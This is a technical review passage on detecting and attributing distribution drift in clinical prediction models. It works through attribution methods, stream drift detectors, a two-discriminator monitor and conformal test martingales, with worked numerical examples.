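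Kolla and colleagues emphasise the COVID-19 pandemic, which kept many people away from hospitals, but the timing fits only partly. They found no significant drift in 2016–2018, and in 2019–2020 the share of flagged veterans with the outcome fell by 1.4 percentage points. The larger fall, of 2.7 percentage points, came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, a step that neither period includes. A 90-day window that began in late December 2019 ended in late March 2020. Even if every admission and death had stopped on 13 March, when the US declared a national emergency, the window would have lost at most 19% of its days, but the outcome rate fell by 20%. Something else probably contributed, perhaps a change in recording or hospital use.

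### Mapping changed inputs against model weights

To look for causes, Kolla and colleagues first measured how far each input had moved. For a yes-or-no input whose share changes from p₁ to p₂, the standardised mean difference is

(p₂ − p₁) / √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/2}

If the share of veterans with a telephone consultation rose from 20% to 30%, for instance, the difference would be 0.23. The researchers counted any difference above 0.1 or below -0.1 as a large shift. They then plotted each input's shift against its odds ratio in the original model, which shows how strongly that input affects the prediction. They treated odds ratios of at least 1.5 or below 0.5 as strong effects.

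Nineteen inputs had shifted markedly, including outpatient visits, telehealth use, hospital admissions, days in hospital, blood pressure, pulse and laboratory results such as albumin. Diagnoses and prescriptions had barely changed. Most of the shifts appeared between 2019 and 2020, after the largest fall in performance. The inputs for the December 2019 scores predate the pandemic, so the switch to telehealth cannot explain why those scores performed worse.

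The map is a sensible way to list possible sources of drift, but it uses no outcomes from later years, so it cannot show whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed. Even if the risk associated with an albumin result had doubled, albumin would be in the same place on the map.

The researchers then retrained the model on 2016 data without the suspect inputs, removing them both all together and one category at a time. The drift did not shrink on any measure. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a few unstable inputs degraded the score, but it does not rule out that they contributed. Inputs overlap, so a model without the number of office visits can recover much of the same information from laboratory tests and diagnoses. More importantly, removing inputs cannot make hospitalisation more common. With 10% of veterans always flagged and the outcome rate down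 by a fifth, the reduced model would have needed much higher sensitivity to avoid the drop.

Kolla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantify changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. They also point out that recalibration may not suit a percentile score. Rescaling the predicted risks without changing their order leaves each veteran's percentile unchanged, so the model flags the same people.

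The drift matters because VA offices use the score to judge care. One measure, the proportion of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit, looked fairly steady at 2.9% for 2018 and 2.8% for 2020. But among those who had a visit, the share who neither entered the hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

### Dividing a loss between inputs and relationship

With labels from both periods, an analyst can go further and estimate how much of a change in performance came from P(X) and how much from P(Y|X). Take two groups of patients. A model's average loss, or error, was 0.1 in the low-risk group and 0.3 in the high-risk group. It is now 0.1 and 0.4, and the groups' shares have moved from 80/20 to 50/50. Combining each mix with each set of losses gives four averages:

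| | Old losses (0.1 and 0.3) | New losses (0.1 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix (80/20) | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| New mix (50/50) | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The loss has risen by 0.11, from 0.14 to 0.25. If the mix of risk groups changes first, the loss rises to 0.20, so the inputs account for 0.06 of the increase and the relationship for the remaining 0.05. If the relationship changes first, the loss rises to 0.16, so the relationship accounts for 0.02 and the inputs for 0.09. Both calculations are correct. They differ by 0.03 because the high-risk group grew by 30 percentage points and its loss grew by 0.1, and the product of these two changes adds to the loss only when both occur.

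The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players, averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players can be added. It gives the inputs (0.06 + 0.09)/2 = 0.075 and the relationship (0.02 + 0.05)/2 = 0.035. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule to drift. The players are the distributions that may have changed, and the value of a set of players is the change in loss when only those distributions take their new form. The attributions add up to the total change, and a distribution that hasn't changed gets zero.

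Nobody observes the off-diagonal cells of the table directly, since no hospital ever had the new mix with the old relationship. Zhang and colleagues estimate them by importance-weighting the old labelled cases. To find the weights, they train classifiers to tell old cases from new ones and convert the classifiers' probabilities into ratios of new to old frequency.

Their method can also split P(X) into finer parts. This requires a causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which others. The method treats each variable's distribution given its direct causes as a separate player. Suppose that 80% of veterans seen in person have an albumin test, compared with 20% of those seen by telephone. If the share seen in person falls from 90% to 50%, the share tested falls from 74% to 50%. A map of standardised differences would flag both visit type and testing. With a graph in which visit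 type affects testing, the method would attribute the change to visit type alone, because the testing rate within each type of visit has not changed.

### Attribution in intensive care and pathology

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to eICU, a database of intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals. They trained a model to predict death at four hospitals in the Midwest and tested it at four in the South, using only 250 southern patients to simulate a hospital with few local labels. The calculation is the same for differences between places as for differences between years. Since earlier work had found little loss of performance in this setting, they also removed some older patients from the training data to create a shift in age.

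The Brier score rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to age. The researchers then added older Midwestern patients to the training data. The retrained model performed 10.8% better in the South, and the gap between regions shrank by 36.6%. It also performed better than models retrained on the merged data or on the 250 southern patients alone. The method found a shift that the researchers had introduced, but the true share due to age is unknown, so the experiment does not show that 29.5% was accurate.

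Another large contribution came from a change in the distribution of vital signs given age and other demographic characteristics. Vital signs and demographic characteristics are both inputs, so this is a change in P(X) rather than a real concept change, even though the distribution is conditional.

In a second experiment, the task was to detect tumour tissue in microscope images from five hospitals. The method attributed most of the accuracy loss to a change in the distribution of images, P(X), rather than in P(Y|X). This agrees with earlier findings that methods using unlabelled images from the new hospital help on this dataset. Comparable methods did little for the Boston sepsis model.

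### Comparing only where the periods overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare old and new losses only where the two periods share support. They define a shared distribution, S, which gives most weight to inputs common in both:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

where p and q are the old and new input distributions. The change in loss then has three parts. The mix moves from old to shared while the old relationship holds, the relationship changes within the shared mix, and the mix moves from shared to new under the new relationship.

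In the two-group example, the shared mix is 68.3% low-risk and 31.7% high-risk. Its average loss is 0.163 under the old relationship and 0.195 under the new one. The three parts are therefore 0.023, 0.032 and 0.055, which again add up to 0.11. The relationship accounts for 0.032, slightly less than the Shapley figure of 0.035. Each method multiplies the high-risk group's extra loss of 0.1 by a share for that group. The share is 20% or 50% when one change comes first, 35% for Shapley, and 31.7% here. Data cannot settle which share is right, because the choice depends on the question being asked.

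To estimate the parts, an analyst trains a classifier to predict from the inputs whether a case is old or new. After adjusting for unequal sample sizes, the analyst weights each old case in proportion to its predicted probability of being new, and each new case in proportion to its predicted probability of being old. This gives the most emphasis to the kinds of cases that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either period. Before rescaling, these weights cannot exceed 1, whereas the ratio q(x)/p(x) can be very large for kinds of patients who were rare in the old data.

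Cai and colleagues show how each part can guide the remedy, using a model that predicts employment from census data. The model was trained in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, but it was only 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(Y|X). The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. When they added it and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A hospital that finds a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes may likewise benefit more from adding a missing input than from collecting data on new patients.

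Two further models had too little training data on older people. One, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate in the general population. The method attributed most of this model's loss to the move from shared to new inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. The other model's training data included older people but had too many young ones. More of its loss came from the move between old and shared inputs, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

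### What the calculations take for granted

Zhang and colleagues use importance weights, so new inputs must fall within the old data's support. Cai and colleagues can still calculate a result when some patients are unlike any in the old data, but they count the loss on those patients as an input shift. If a hospital opens a children's ward and the model does badly there, the third part will grow whether or not the children's risks differ from those of adults with the same readings. When the periods have no inputs in common, as with the raw item numbers in the Boston records, there is no shared distribution to calculate.

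Causal structure is a harder assumption to check. Zhang and colleagues' method requires the correct causal graph, no unobserved variables, and distributions that change independently of one another. They describe two simple processes that raise a model's loss by the same amount. In the first, the outcome causes the input and the outcome's distribution changes, which is label shift. In the second, the input causes the outcome and the input's distribution changes, which is virtual drift. The correct attribution depends on which process produced the data, and observational data alone is generally not enough to determine the direction of causation. Hospital records also leave out many variables, and a pandemic changes visits, tests and admissions together.

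Cai and colleagues' method divides a loss in performance between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X) without a graph. But it doesn't break the P(X) share down further, and the P(Y|X) share can reflect an unrecorded variable, as it did with education in Maryland.

Both methods divide up a change in loss, not a change in risk. Suppose a model predicts 7.7% for every patient and the true risk falls from 7.7% to 6.2%, the figures from the kidney-injury study. The Brier score improves from 0.071 to 0.058 because rarer outcomes are easier to predict, even though the model now overestimates every patient's risk. Attribution would correctly show that the changed relationship reduced the loss, so a hospital looking only for causes of harm would overlook the change. Replacing the loss with outcome minus prediction avoids this problem, because the average difference at given inputs changes only if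 the risk changes. Increases in risk for some patients can still cancel decreases for others.

The standard methods also use averages that hide such differences. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a procedure called SHIFT. It first tests whether a change in inputs, or in outcomes given inputs, has caused an unacceptably large loss of performance in any subgroup. If so, it tests whether changes in particular variables can explain the loss. The VA has the data to analyze the CAN score this way, including outcomes for more than five million veterans in each year. The comparison to start with is between December 2018 and December 2019, when the outcome rate fell by a fifth but the average prediction did not change.

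## A benchmark that asks drift detectors which kind of drift occurred

The attribution methods applied to intensive-care and census data start from two groups that an analyst has already chosen, whereas a stream detector has to find the change itself. It reads records as they arrive and raises an alarm when something seems to have changed. Researchers usually grade it on speed, false alarms and missed changes. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) also graded detectors on whether the alarm identified the right type of drift. Most standard detectors cannot identify the type because they use only part of the data.

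### Detectors that read a model's errors

*Learning with Drift Detection*, by Gama, Medas and colleagues, introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which checks each prediction against its outcome. After i patients, p is the share of predictions that were wrong, with standard error s = √{p(1 − p)/i}. DDM stores the values of p and s from when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. It then trains a new model using only the examples that arrived after the warning.

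The earlier rule, which raises an alert for every high-lactate patient, is wrong for 16% of patients at release, so after 1,000 patients s is about 1.2 percentage points and the drift limit is 19.5%. If the lactate mix then becomes even, every predicted risk stays correct, but the rule is wrong for 32.5% of new patients, and p + s reaches the limit after about 170 of them. After the real concept change, the rule is wrong for only 21.5% of new patients, and DDM needs about 890 of them to detect the drift, roughly five times as many.

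The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the gap between consecutive errors, which helps it catch gradual changes. According to Khan and Sadaoui, it tracks the average gap plus two standard deviations and records the highest value reached so far. It issues a warning when the current value falls below 95% of that peak and declares drift below 90%. In the lactate example, the average gap shrinks from about six patients to three after the virtual drift, and to between four and five after the real concept change.

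The Page-Hinkley test adds up the differences between each new value and the average, and signals a change when the total passes a threshold (Gözüaçık, Büyükçakır and colleagues, 2019, *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection with a Discriminative Classifier*). If the values are 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, a lasting rise in errors pushes the total up.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps recent errors in a window and checks whether the window can be split into an older and a newer part with clearly different error rates. If so, it drops the older part. The difference required shrinks as the two parts grow. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) gives bounds on ADWIN's rates of false alarms and missed changes, but those bounds apply to changes in the average of whatever it monitors. If that is the error rate, a correct alarm can still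 be due to virtual drift.

All four detectors receive only a record of whether each prediction was right or wrong, without the inputs. They therefore cannot distinguish a rise in errors caused by patients who are harder to predict from one that occurs because the risks for similar patients have changed. The usual response to an alarm is still to retrain. DDM replaces the model after every alarm, and so does the general procedure in Khan and Sadaoui's survey, using recent data. Oda therefore counts each of these alarms as an implied claim of real concept change.

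### A classifier that tells old inputs from new

D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector of Gözüaçık and colleagues, does not use outcomes. It keeps a window of the latest records, splits them into old and new, and trains a logistic regression to tell the two sets apart from their inputs. If the classifier's AUROC reaches a threshold, the sets differ enough for D3 to declare drift and discard the old records. Otherwise it drops a few of the oldest records and repeats the test once new ones have replaced them. By default, D3 compares 100 old records with 10 new ones and uses a threshold of 0.70.

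A classifier of this kind is called a domain classifier. In the lactate example, its AUROC stays at 0.5 under the real concept change because the inputs have not changed. The move to an even lactate mix raises the AUROC to 0.65. This is below D3's default threshold, but with only 10 new records, chance could easily push it above. Gözüaçık and colleagues state that D3 cannot detect changes in P(Y|X) alone and that it raises unnecessary alarms under virtual drift.

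Oda counts a D3 alarm as a claim of virtual drift because D3 uses only the inputs. Gözüaçık and colleagues instead reset their prediction model after every alarm, whichever detector had raised it. D3 achieved the best average rank for accuracy across eight datasets, ahead of ADWIN, DDM and EDDM. An alarm can therefore be useful without identifying the type of drift, at least when each outcome is available right after its prediction, as in those tests.

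### A separate measure for each kind of change

Oda's monitor compares a reference window with a recent window, and unlike D3 it uses the outcomes too. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of records from the two windows and lets Z mark which window each record came from. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It splits exactly into two parts:

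I(Z;X,Y) = I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X)

The left side measures how much information a patient's inputs and outcome together give about the window. The input term, I(Z;X), measures the information from the inputs alone. The relationship term, I(Z;Y|X), measures how much the outcome adds once the inputs are known.

If 40% of high-lactate patients have the outcome in both windows, learning that one of these patients had the outcome doesn't help identify which window the patient came from. The same is true at every other value of the inputs when P(Y|X) has not changed, so the relationship term is zero under virtual drift, no matter how large the drift is. The next table gives both terms for the changes in the lactate example, in natural-logarithm units, where complete uncertainty about the window is ln 2, or 0.693.

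| Change since release | Input term | Relationship term |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual drift | 0.051 | 0 |
| Real concept change | 0 | 0.013 |
| Label shift | 0.002 | 0.008 |

To estimate the terms, the monitor trains two classifiers, called discriminators, to predict which window a record came from. The first uses only the inputs, like D3's classifier, and the second uses the inputs and the outcome. The monitor then computes each discriminator's cross-entropy on records held out from training. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the discriminator gave to the correct window. Lower is better, and a discriminator that always assigns 50% to each window scores 0.693. The input term is 0.693 minus the first discriminator's score, and the relationship term is the first discriminator's score minus the second's.

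For the virtual drift in the table, both discriminators would ideally score 0.642, because the outcome doesn't help. For the real concept change, the inputs-only discriminator can do no better than 0.693, while the one that also sees the outcome can reach 0.680.

This approach avoids a problem in the Boston studies, where a poor fit could make retraining look beneficial even though no risk had changed. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, reproduced the problem in a simulation by training a model on each of two datasets and testing it on the other. The relationship between inputs and outcomes was identical in both datasets, but as their inputs moved apart, a score based on the extra errors rose from 0.001 to 0.346. The estimated relationship term stayed within 0.002 of zero.

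Real discriminators are imperfect, however. If the inputs-only discriminator scores ε₁ worse than the best possible and the other scores ε₂ worse, then

estimated relationship term = true term + ε₁ − ε₂

A poor inputs-only discriminator can therefore create a false signal, and a poor joint discriminator can hide a true one. In most of Oda's tests, the estimate was too low. But in one deliberately difficult case, the spread of the inputs changed in a way that a linear discriminator could not learn, and the estimate was 0.024 when the true value was zero. More flexible discriminators reduced the estimate to −0.003. The false signal of 0.024 was nearly twice as large as the true signal from the real concept change in the table, in which the risk for low-lactate patients tripled.

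### Three verdicts and a ceiling

The monitor uses the two estimates to choose one of three verdicts. It reports "real" when the relationship term exceeds a minimum size and is large compared with its sampling error. It reports "virtual" when only the input term has crossed its threshold. It reports "incomparable" when the input term exceeds 90% of ln 2, which means the windows barely overlap. The recommended responses are to retrain after "real", reweight or recalibrate after "virtual", and collect data or choose a new reference window after "incomparable".

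The third verdict is needed because the two terms share a fixed total. Let H stand for entropy, the amount of uncertainty. Before seeing a record, an analyst has ln 2 of uncertainty about which window it came from. Seeing the record cannot remove more uncertainty than there was:

I(Z;X,Y) = H(Z) − H(Z|X,Y) ≤ H(Z) = ln 2

Subtracting the input term from both sides gives the ceiling:

I(Z;Y|X) ≤ ln 2 − I(Z;X)

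If the inputs alone identify the window, the input term is ln 2 and the relationship term must be zero, even if the risks changed. This happens with the raw item numbers in the Boston records, which are enough to identify the record system in use. In such cases, a relationship term of zero is not evidence that the risks stayed the same.

The problem also occurs well below the 90% limit. Suppose 20% of patients in each window belong to types seen in both windows, with the same lactate mix as at release, and the other 80% belong to types seen in only one. The input term is then 80% of ln 2, which is low enough for a "virtual" verdict. If the real concept change in the table affects everyone in the shared 20%, the relationship term is 0.2 × 0.013 = 0.0026. A discriminator could easily fail to detect a difference that small, and the hospital would conclude that only its inputs had changed.

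Mixed drift, including label shift, gets a "real" verdict whenever the relationship term crosses its threshold. For label shift, the monitor would then recommend retraining even though adjusting the model's intercept would be enough. A "real" verdict can also come from a change in something the hospital does not record, such as the infection in the earlier example.

A change in how staff record the outcome has the same effect. In Oda's companion paper, swapping the labels of two easily confused forest types in 22% of a land-cover dataset's records left every input measure at zero but produced a clear signal in the relationship term. Real differences between groups of people labelling photographs were too small to detect.

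### How the detectors performed

The benchmark in *What Changed?* uses four kinds of artificial data stream, each 20,000 samples long. Three of them change at sample 10,000:

- In the SEA streams, the label depends on a threshold, and the threshold moves.
- In the STAGGER streams, named after Schlimmer and Granger's program, the rule that assigns labels to objects changes.
- In the covariate streams, the inputs change and the rule does not.
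- The null streams never change.

SEA and STAGGER test real concept change, and the covariate streams test virtual drift. Oda generated each kind of stream ten times with different random numbers, making 40 runs in all. The error-based detectors monitored a logistic regression that kept learning from the stream.

The following results are for the detectors' default settings. Delay is the number of samples between a change and its detection.

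| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Correct type | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% of SEA changes | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| EDDM | 100% | – | – | – |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | All SEA and STAGGER changes | 50% | 1,000 |
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

Oda's monitor made no mistakes, but 40 runs is a small sample. Oda calculates that zero false alarms in 40 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%. The same calculation for the 30 runs that contained a change gives a true miss rate of up to about 12%.

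The 50% figures for correct type follow largely from the scoring. The other detectors never name a type, as Oda acknowledges, so a detector whose every alarm is treated as "retrain" will be right about real concept change and wrong about virtual drift. D3's score is odd because, according to the caption, it covers only detected changes. D3 detected only the covariate changes, and "virtual" was right for all of them. A score of 50% makes sense only if the undetected real changes count as errors.

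DDM raised a false alarm on 80% of the runs with no change. Gama and colleagues had reported that it raised none on a set of census records, which they took as evidence of robustness. The difference may come partly from how often DDM checks for drift. It compares the current error rate with the lowest on record after every sample, so over 20,000 samples the error rate has many opportunities to exceed the limit of three standard errors by chance.

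Oda also tried to tune each detector until it raised no false alarms on null streams, using different streams from those in the final test. None of the settings tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. Page-Hinkley and ADWIN could be tuned this way, but Page-Hinkley then missed every SEA change and ADWIN missed 60% of them. The detectors that could be tuned still raised alarms on the covariate streams, where the implied advice to retrain was wrong. Oda ran the same test on WATCH, a monitor that adjusts for mild input shifts. WATCH reacted much faster to sharp changes but missed some SEA changes.

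The SEA changes are probably hard to detect because they reduce accuracy only a little. A model that never adapted was 86.7% accurate on these streams, compared with 92.3% for one retrained at the known time of the change. The online logistic regression would also have recovered some of its accuracy by itself, so its errors became less frequent. A locked hospital model would keep making them, which should make the change easier to catch with error-based detectors.

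The STAGGER changes are far larger than most clinical ones. In Gama and colleagues' version, the first rule labels an object positive if it is small and red, and the second labels it positive if it is green or circular. If all 12 combinations of size, colour and shape are equally common, nine of them change label. When the labels follow a deterministic rule both before and after the change, and the input distribution stays the same, the relationship term equals ln 2 times the share of labels that change. Here it would be 0.52, about 40 times the value for the real concept change in the lactate example. A perfect score on STAGGER is therefore weak evidence that a detector could identify a rise in risk from 5% to 15%.

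### Insects at different temperatures

Oda also applied the monitor to INSECTS, a stream of real measurements of flying insects from an optical sensor. Temperature affects the measurements, so *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) created drift by arranging the records by temperature in a chosen pattern and then leaving temperature out of the data. The stream with sudden changes has five. It begins at 30°C, drops to 20°C and later rises to about 35°C.

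The monitor found mixed drift at all five changes, with an input term of 0.26 to 0.31 and a relationship term of 0.13 to 0.24. When Oda compared every segment of the stream with every other, the relationship term was at most 0.03 between any two of the first, third and sixth segments. The monitor had detected that similar conditions had returned, without using temperature data. A hospital could use a similar comparison to check whether this winter's risks match last winter's. If they do, an old model might be worth bringing back.

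The relationship term is positive here partly because temperature is missing. If the data included it, temperature alone would identify most segments, the input term would approach ln 2, and the verdict would become "incomparable", even though the insects and sensor readings would be the same. INSECTS is real data with known change points, which is rare, but its drift is real concept change only relative to the inputs its creators chose to keep.

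### Whether knowing the type changed the result

Oda compared several policies for responding to alarms to test whether diagnosing the type of drift leads to better decisions. The "typed" policy retrained the model on 2,000 labelled samples after a "real" diagnosis and left it unchanged after a "virtual" one. The table shows average accuracy, and the last column gives the number of labels each policy used for retraining on the covariate streams.

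| Policy | SEA | STAGGER | Covariate | Retraining labels, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapt | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Always retrain after an alarm | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 2,000 |
| Retrain once at the known change | 0.923 | 0.846 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Typed | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0 |

After real concept change, the typed policy retrained, as the always-retrain policy did, and got the same results. The two differed only under virtual drift, where always retraining used 2,000 labels that the typed policy did not and gained just 0.002 in accuracy.

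The saving is smaller than the table suggests, because the table leaves out the outcomes that the typed policy needed to calculate the relationship term. A hospital that records every death anyway may not need to collect extra labels for retraining. The stronger reason to avoid an unnecessary update is that the new model needs validation and may be worse than the old one, particularly if few patients had the outcome. Oda warns that needless retraining can harm calibration, but this experiment measured only accuracy, which improved slightly.

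The covariate streams also favoured leaving the model alone, because Oda's model was still correct for the new inputs. A crude model might be wrong for them, so the hospital would still have to check calibration even after a detector correctly identified the drift as virtual.

### The delay on a hospital ward

On a ward that records 20 outcomes a day, the monitor's delay of 500 to 1,650 samples would last 25 to 83 days. If the outcome is death within 14 days, waiting for labels would extend the delay to between 39 and 97 days. Collecting 2,000 labelled patients after a change would take 100 days. A brief disturbance, such as the one the Toronto monitor detected in April 2020, could be over before this monitor identified its type.

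Oda tested the effect of late labels. With immediate labels, the monitor detected real concept change after 1,300 samples. When labels arrived 1,000 or 2,000 samples late, detection took 2,300 or 3,300 samples respectively, so the full label delay was added to the detection time. Late labels did not affect detection of virtual drift, because the input term does not use outcomes.

Mixed drift could cause more trouble because the input term might cross its threshold weeks before the relationship term, and the monitor would then report "virtual" first. After an alarm, the monitor also replaces its reference window with data from after the change. By the time the outcomes arrived, it would be comparing risks from after the change with each other and could miss the change in risk altogether. Oda's account of the late-label test does not mention mixed drift. A hospital could reduce the danger by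 treating an early "virtual" result as provisional and keeping the old reference window until the outcomes are known.

Checking for drift repeatedly adds a further delay. An ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data, and on borderline cases repeated looks led to a firm verdict in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two possible actions. Oda's alternative resembles a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with one unit of money, and its expected profit is zero or less if the hypothesis is true. Its chance of ever reaching 40 units is then at most 1 in 40, no matter how often it checks the data. The paper puts the extra delay at 20% in one place and at 1.8 to 2.6 times the usual delay for clear changes in another.

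Hospital records also have far more inputs than the artificial streams. In the companion paper, Oda hid a change affecting 30% of labels among increasing numbers of irrelevant inputs. With 6,000 samples in each dataset, random-forest discriminators separated real from virtual drift perfectly with 128 inputs. With 12,000 samples, a different kind of tree model succeeded with 512 inputs. The Toronto model used 546 numbers per patient, and the ward would need 600 days to collect the 12,000 outcomes for one window. A hospital could give the discriminators a short list of important inputs instead, but the result would then apply only to those inputs.

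None of these experiments used clinical data, and none of the artificial streams contained repeated records from the same patient. In hourly data, a patient's records would mostly fall within one window. If some were in the discriminators' training data and others in the test data, the discriminators could identify the window by recognising the patient. The input term would then rise even if the ward's patient mix had not changed, leaving the relationship term less room to show a real change. Keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of the split would prevent this. Oda gives a related warning about inputs that always increase with time, such as an index number, because they separate any two windows. Sequential admission numbers would have the same effect in a hospital.

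### A detector that claims to need no new labels

In *A Robust Drift Detection Algorithm with High Accuracy and Low False Positives*, Fuccellaro, Simon and Zemmari say that the Real-Drift Detector detects real drift and ignores virtual drift without using labels after deployment, which would avoid the wait for outcomes. As Tan and colleagues noted, only virtual and mixed drift can be detected without labels, so the claim must depend on an additional assumption.

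The detector first fits a decision tree to old labelled data. The tree divides patients into groups, called leaves, in which most patients have the same outcome. The detector discards leaves with fewer than 20 records and leaves where more than 20% of records belong to the minority class. New records then pass through the tree, and in each remaining leaf the detector compares the spread of every input with its spread in the old data. A leaf counts as drifting if enough inputs differ (30% by default). The detector raises an alarm if enough leaves are drifting, giving more weight to purer leaves.

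Fuccellaro and colleagues base the detector on the intuition that real drift changes which leaves the records fall into, and so changes the inputs within them. This fails for a pure real concept change, because the same kinds of patient still fall into the same leaves with the same readings. In the lactate example, the detector would also discard a leaf containing all the high-lactate patients, because their 40% risk makes it too impure. Such leaves would contain many of the patients doctors most want to monitor.

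The experiments could not expose this weakness because every simulated drift altered the inputs. The researchers created "real" drift by shuffling the most informative quarter of the inputs or adding random noise to them, and "virtual" drift by doing the same to the least informative quarter. They classified each case by whether a model's accuracy fell. On a dataset of census records, for example, adding noise to the most informative inputs reduced accuracy from 0.85 to 0.28, while adding it to the least informative ones had no effect.

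Corrupting an informative input usually changes P(Y|X), since a noisy lactate reading is weaker evidence of illness than an accurate one. It also changes P(X), so these cases are mixed drift. The detector had the best combined score on seven of ten real datasets, which is good evidence that it can distinguish harmful input changes from harmless ones. This could help find a faulty analyser, but it does not help detect the effect of a new treatment or disease strain that leaves the readings unchanged.

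### A model that responds differently to each type

Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira (2021), in *Tackling Virtual and Real Concept Drifts*, built the distinction into the prediction model itself. Their system, OGMMF-VRD, represents each class as a set of Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of points. It assigns a new record to the class of the cloud that fits it best, and updates the clouds once the true label arrives. There are three kinds of update:

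- For virtual drift, it adds a new cloud when a record lies further from the existing clouds of its own class than any record in the training data did.
- For mild real concept change, it moves and reshapes the nearest cloud of the correct class.
- For severe real concept change, it starts again with a new model when EDDM signals that errors have increased. While it collects data, it can reuse the best of up to 20 stored models.

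These rules can mistake real concept change for virtual drift. Suppose patients with normal readings begin to die. Their records are far from the clouds for earlier deaths, so the system adds a new cloud, as it does for virtual drift. But the hospital has always had patients with normal readings, and it is their risk that has changed.

Oliveira and colleagues tested the system on seven artificial and three real datasets. On average, it was significantly more accurate than three other systems said to handle both types of drift, but not significantly more accurate than two ensembles, which combine many models and don't distinguish between the types. On one dataset with only virtual drift, its accuracy was 0.827, compared with 0.850 for the better ensemble.

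The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The updates for virtual and mild real drift gave a small but significant benefit on four of the seven artificial datasets. Starting again after an EDDM alarm helped on all seven, including those with only virtual drift, which is surprising because old cases remain valid after virtual drift. But these datasets have only two or three inputs and roughly balanced classes, so a new model can learn quickly from a few hundred examples. A hospital with 20 outcomes a day and few deaths would lose much more by starting again.

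The system's noise filter suits hospitals even less. To avoid learning from mislabelled records, it ignores a new record if all five of its nearest neighbours have a different label. Among patients with a 5% risk of death, the five nearest neighbours of a patient who dies will all be survivors about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the filter would discard most deaths as noise. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the system performs poorly when one class is much rarer than the other and does not handle labels that arrive late.

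## WATCH: a monitor that adjusts for mild input shifts

Oda's monitor compares whole windows of records, so even a drastic change takes hundreds of samples to detect. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that updates its evidence after every outcome. It also adjusts for changes in the mix of inputs, so mild virtual drift should not set off an alarm.

### Ranking each new error

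The method needs a calibration set of past patients with known outcomes who were not in the model's training data. Each patient gets a nonconformity score, which measures how far the prediction was from what happened. If the model outputs probabilities, the score can be one minus the probability it gave to what actually happened. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% scores 0.6 if the outcome occurs and 0.4 if it doesn't.

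When a new patient's outcome arrives, the conformal p-value shows where that patient's score ranks among the calibration scores:

p = (number of larger scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration patients, the equal scores include the new patient's own, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If four of 99 calibration patients have larger scores than the new patient and none ties, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05. When new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration set, every rank is equally likely, so the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Small p-values become more common when the model's errors grow.

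The next table works this out for the lactate example, assuming a large calibration set from the time of release.

| Patient | Score | Range of p-values | Share at release | Share after virtual drift | Share after real concept change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low lactate, outcome | 0.95 | 0 to 0.04 | 4% | 2.5% | 12% |
| High lactate, outcome | 0.60 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 8% | 20% | 10.5% |
| High lactate, no outcome | 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.24 | 12% | 30% | 9.5% |
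| Low lactate, no outcome | 0.05 | 0.24 to 1 | 76% | 47.5% | 68% |

At release, each share equals the width of its range, so the p-values are uniform and average 0.5. After the real concept change, the average falls to 0.45. After virtual drift, it falls to 0.37, even though every predicted risk is still correct. Without an adjustment, these p-values would mislead a hospital in the same way as DDM's error counts.

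### Betting against uniform p-values

A single small p-value proves little, and an ordinary test repeated indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, as Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out. Like Oda's alternative to repeated testing, WATCH relies on a series of imaginary bets. The wealth starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by

1 + e(p − 0.5)

where e is −1, 0 or 1 and must be fixed before p is known. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the factor averages exactly 1 whatever the bet, so the expected wealth stays at 1. A process with this property is a martingale, and this one is a conformal test martingale.

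The limit on false alarms follows from the expected wealth, which is no more than 1 even if the betting stops as soon as the wealth reaches c. Runs that reach c contribute at least c times their probability to this expected value, so their probability is at most 1/c. With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the hospital keeps monitoring.

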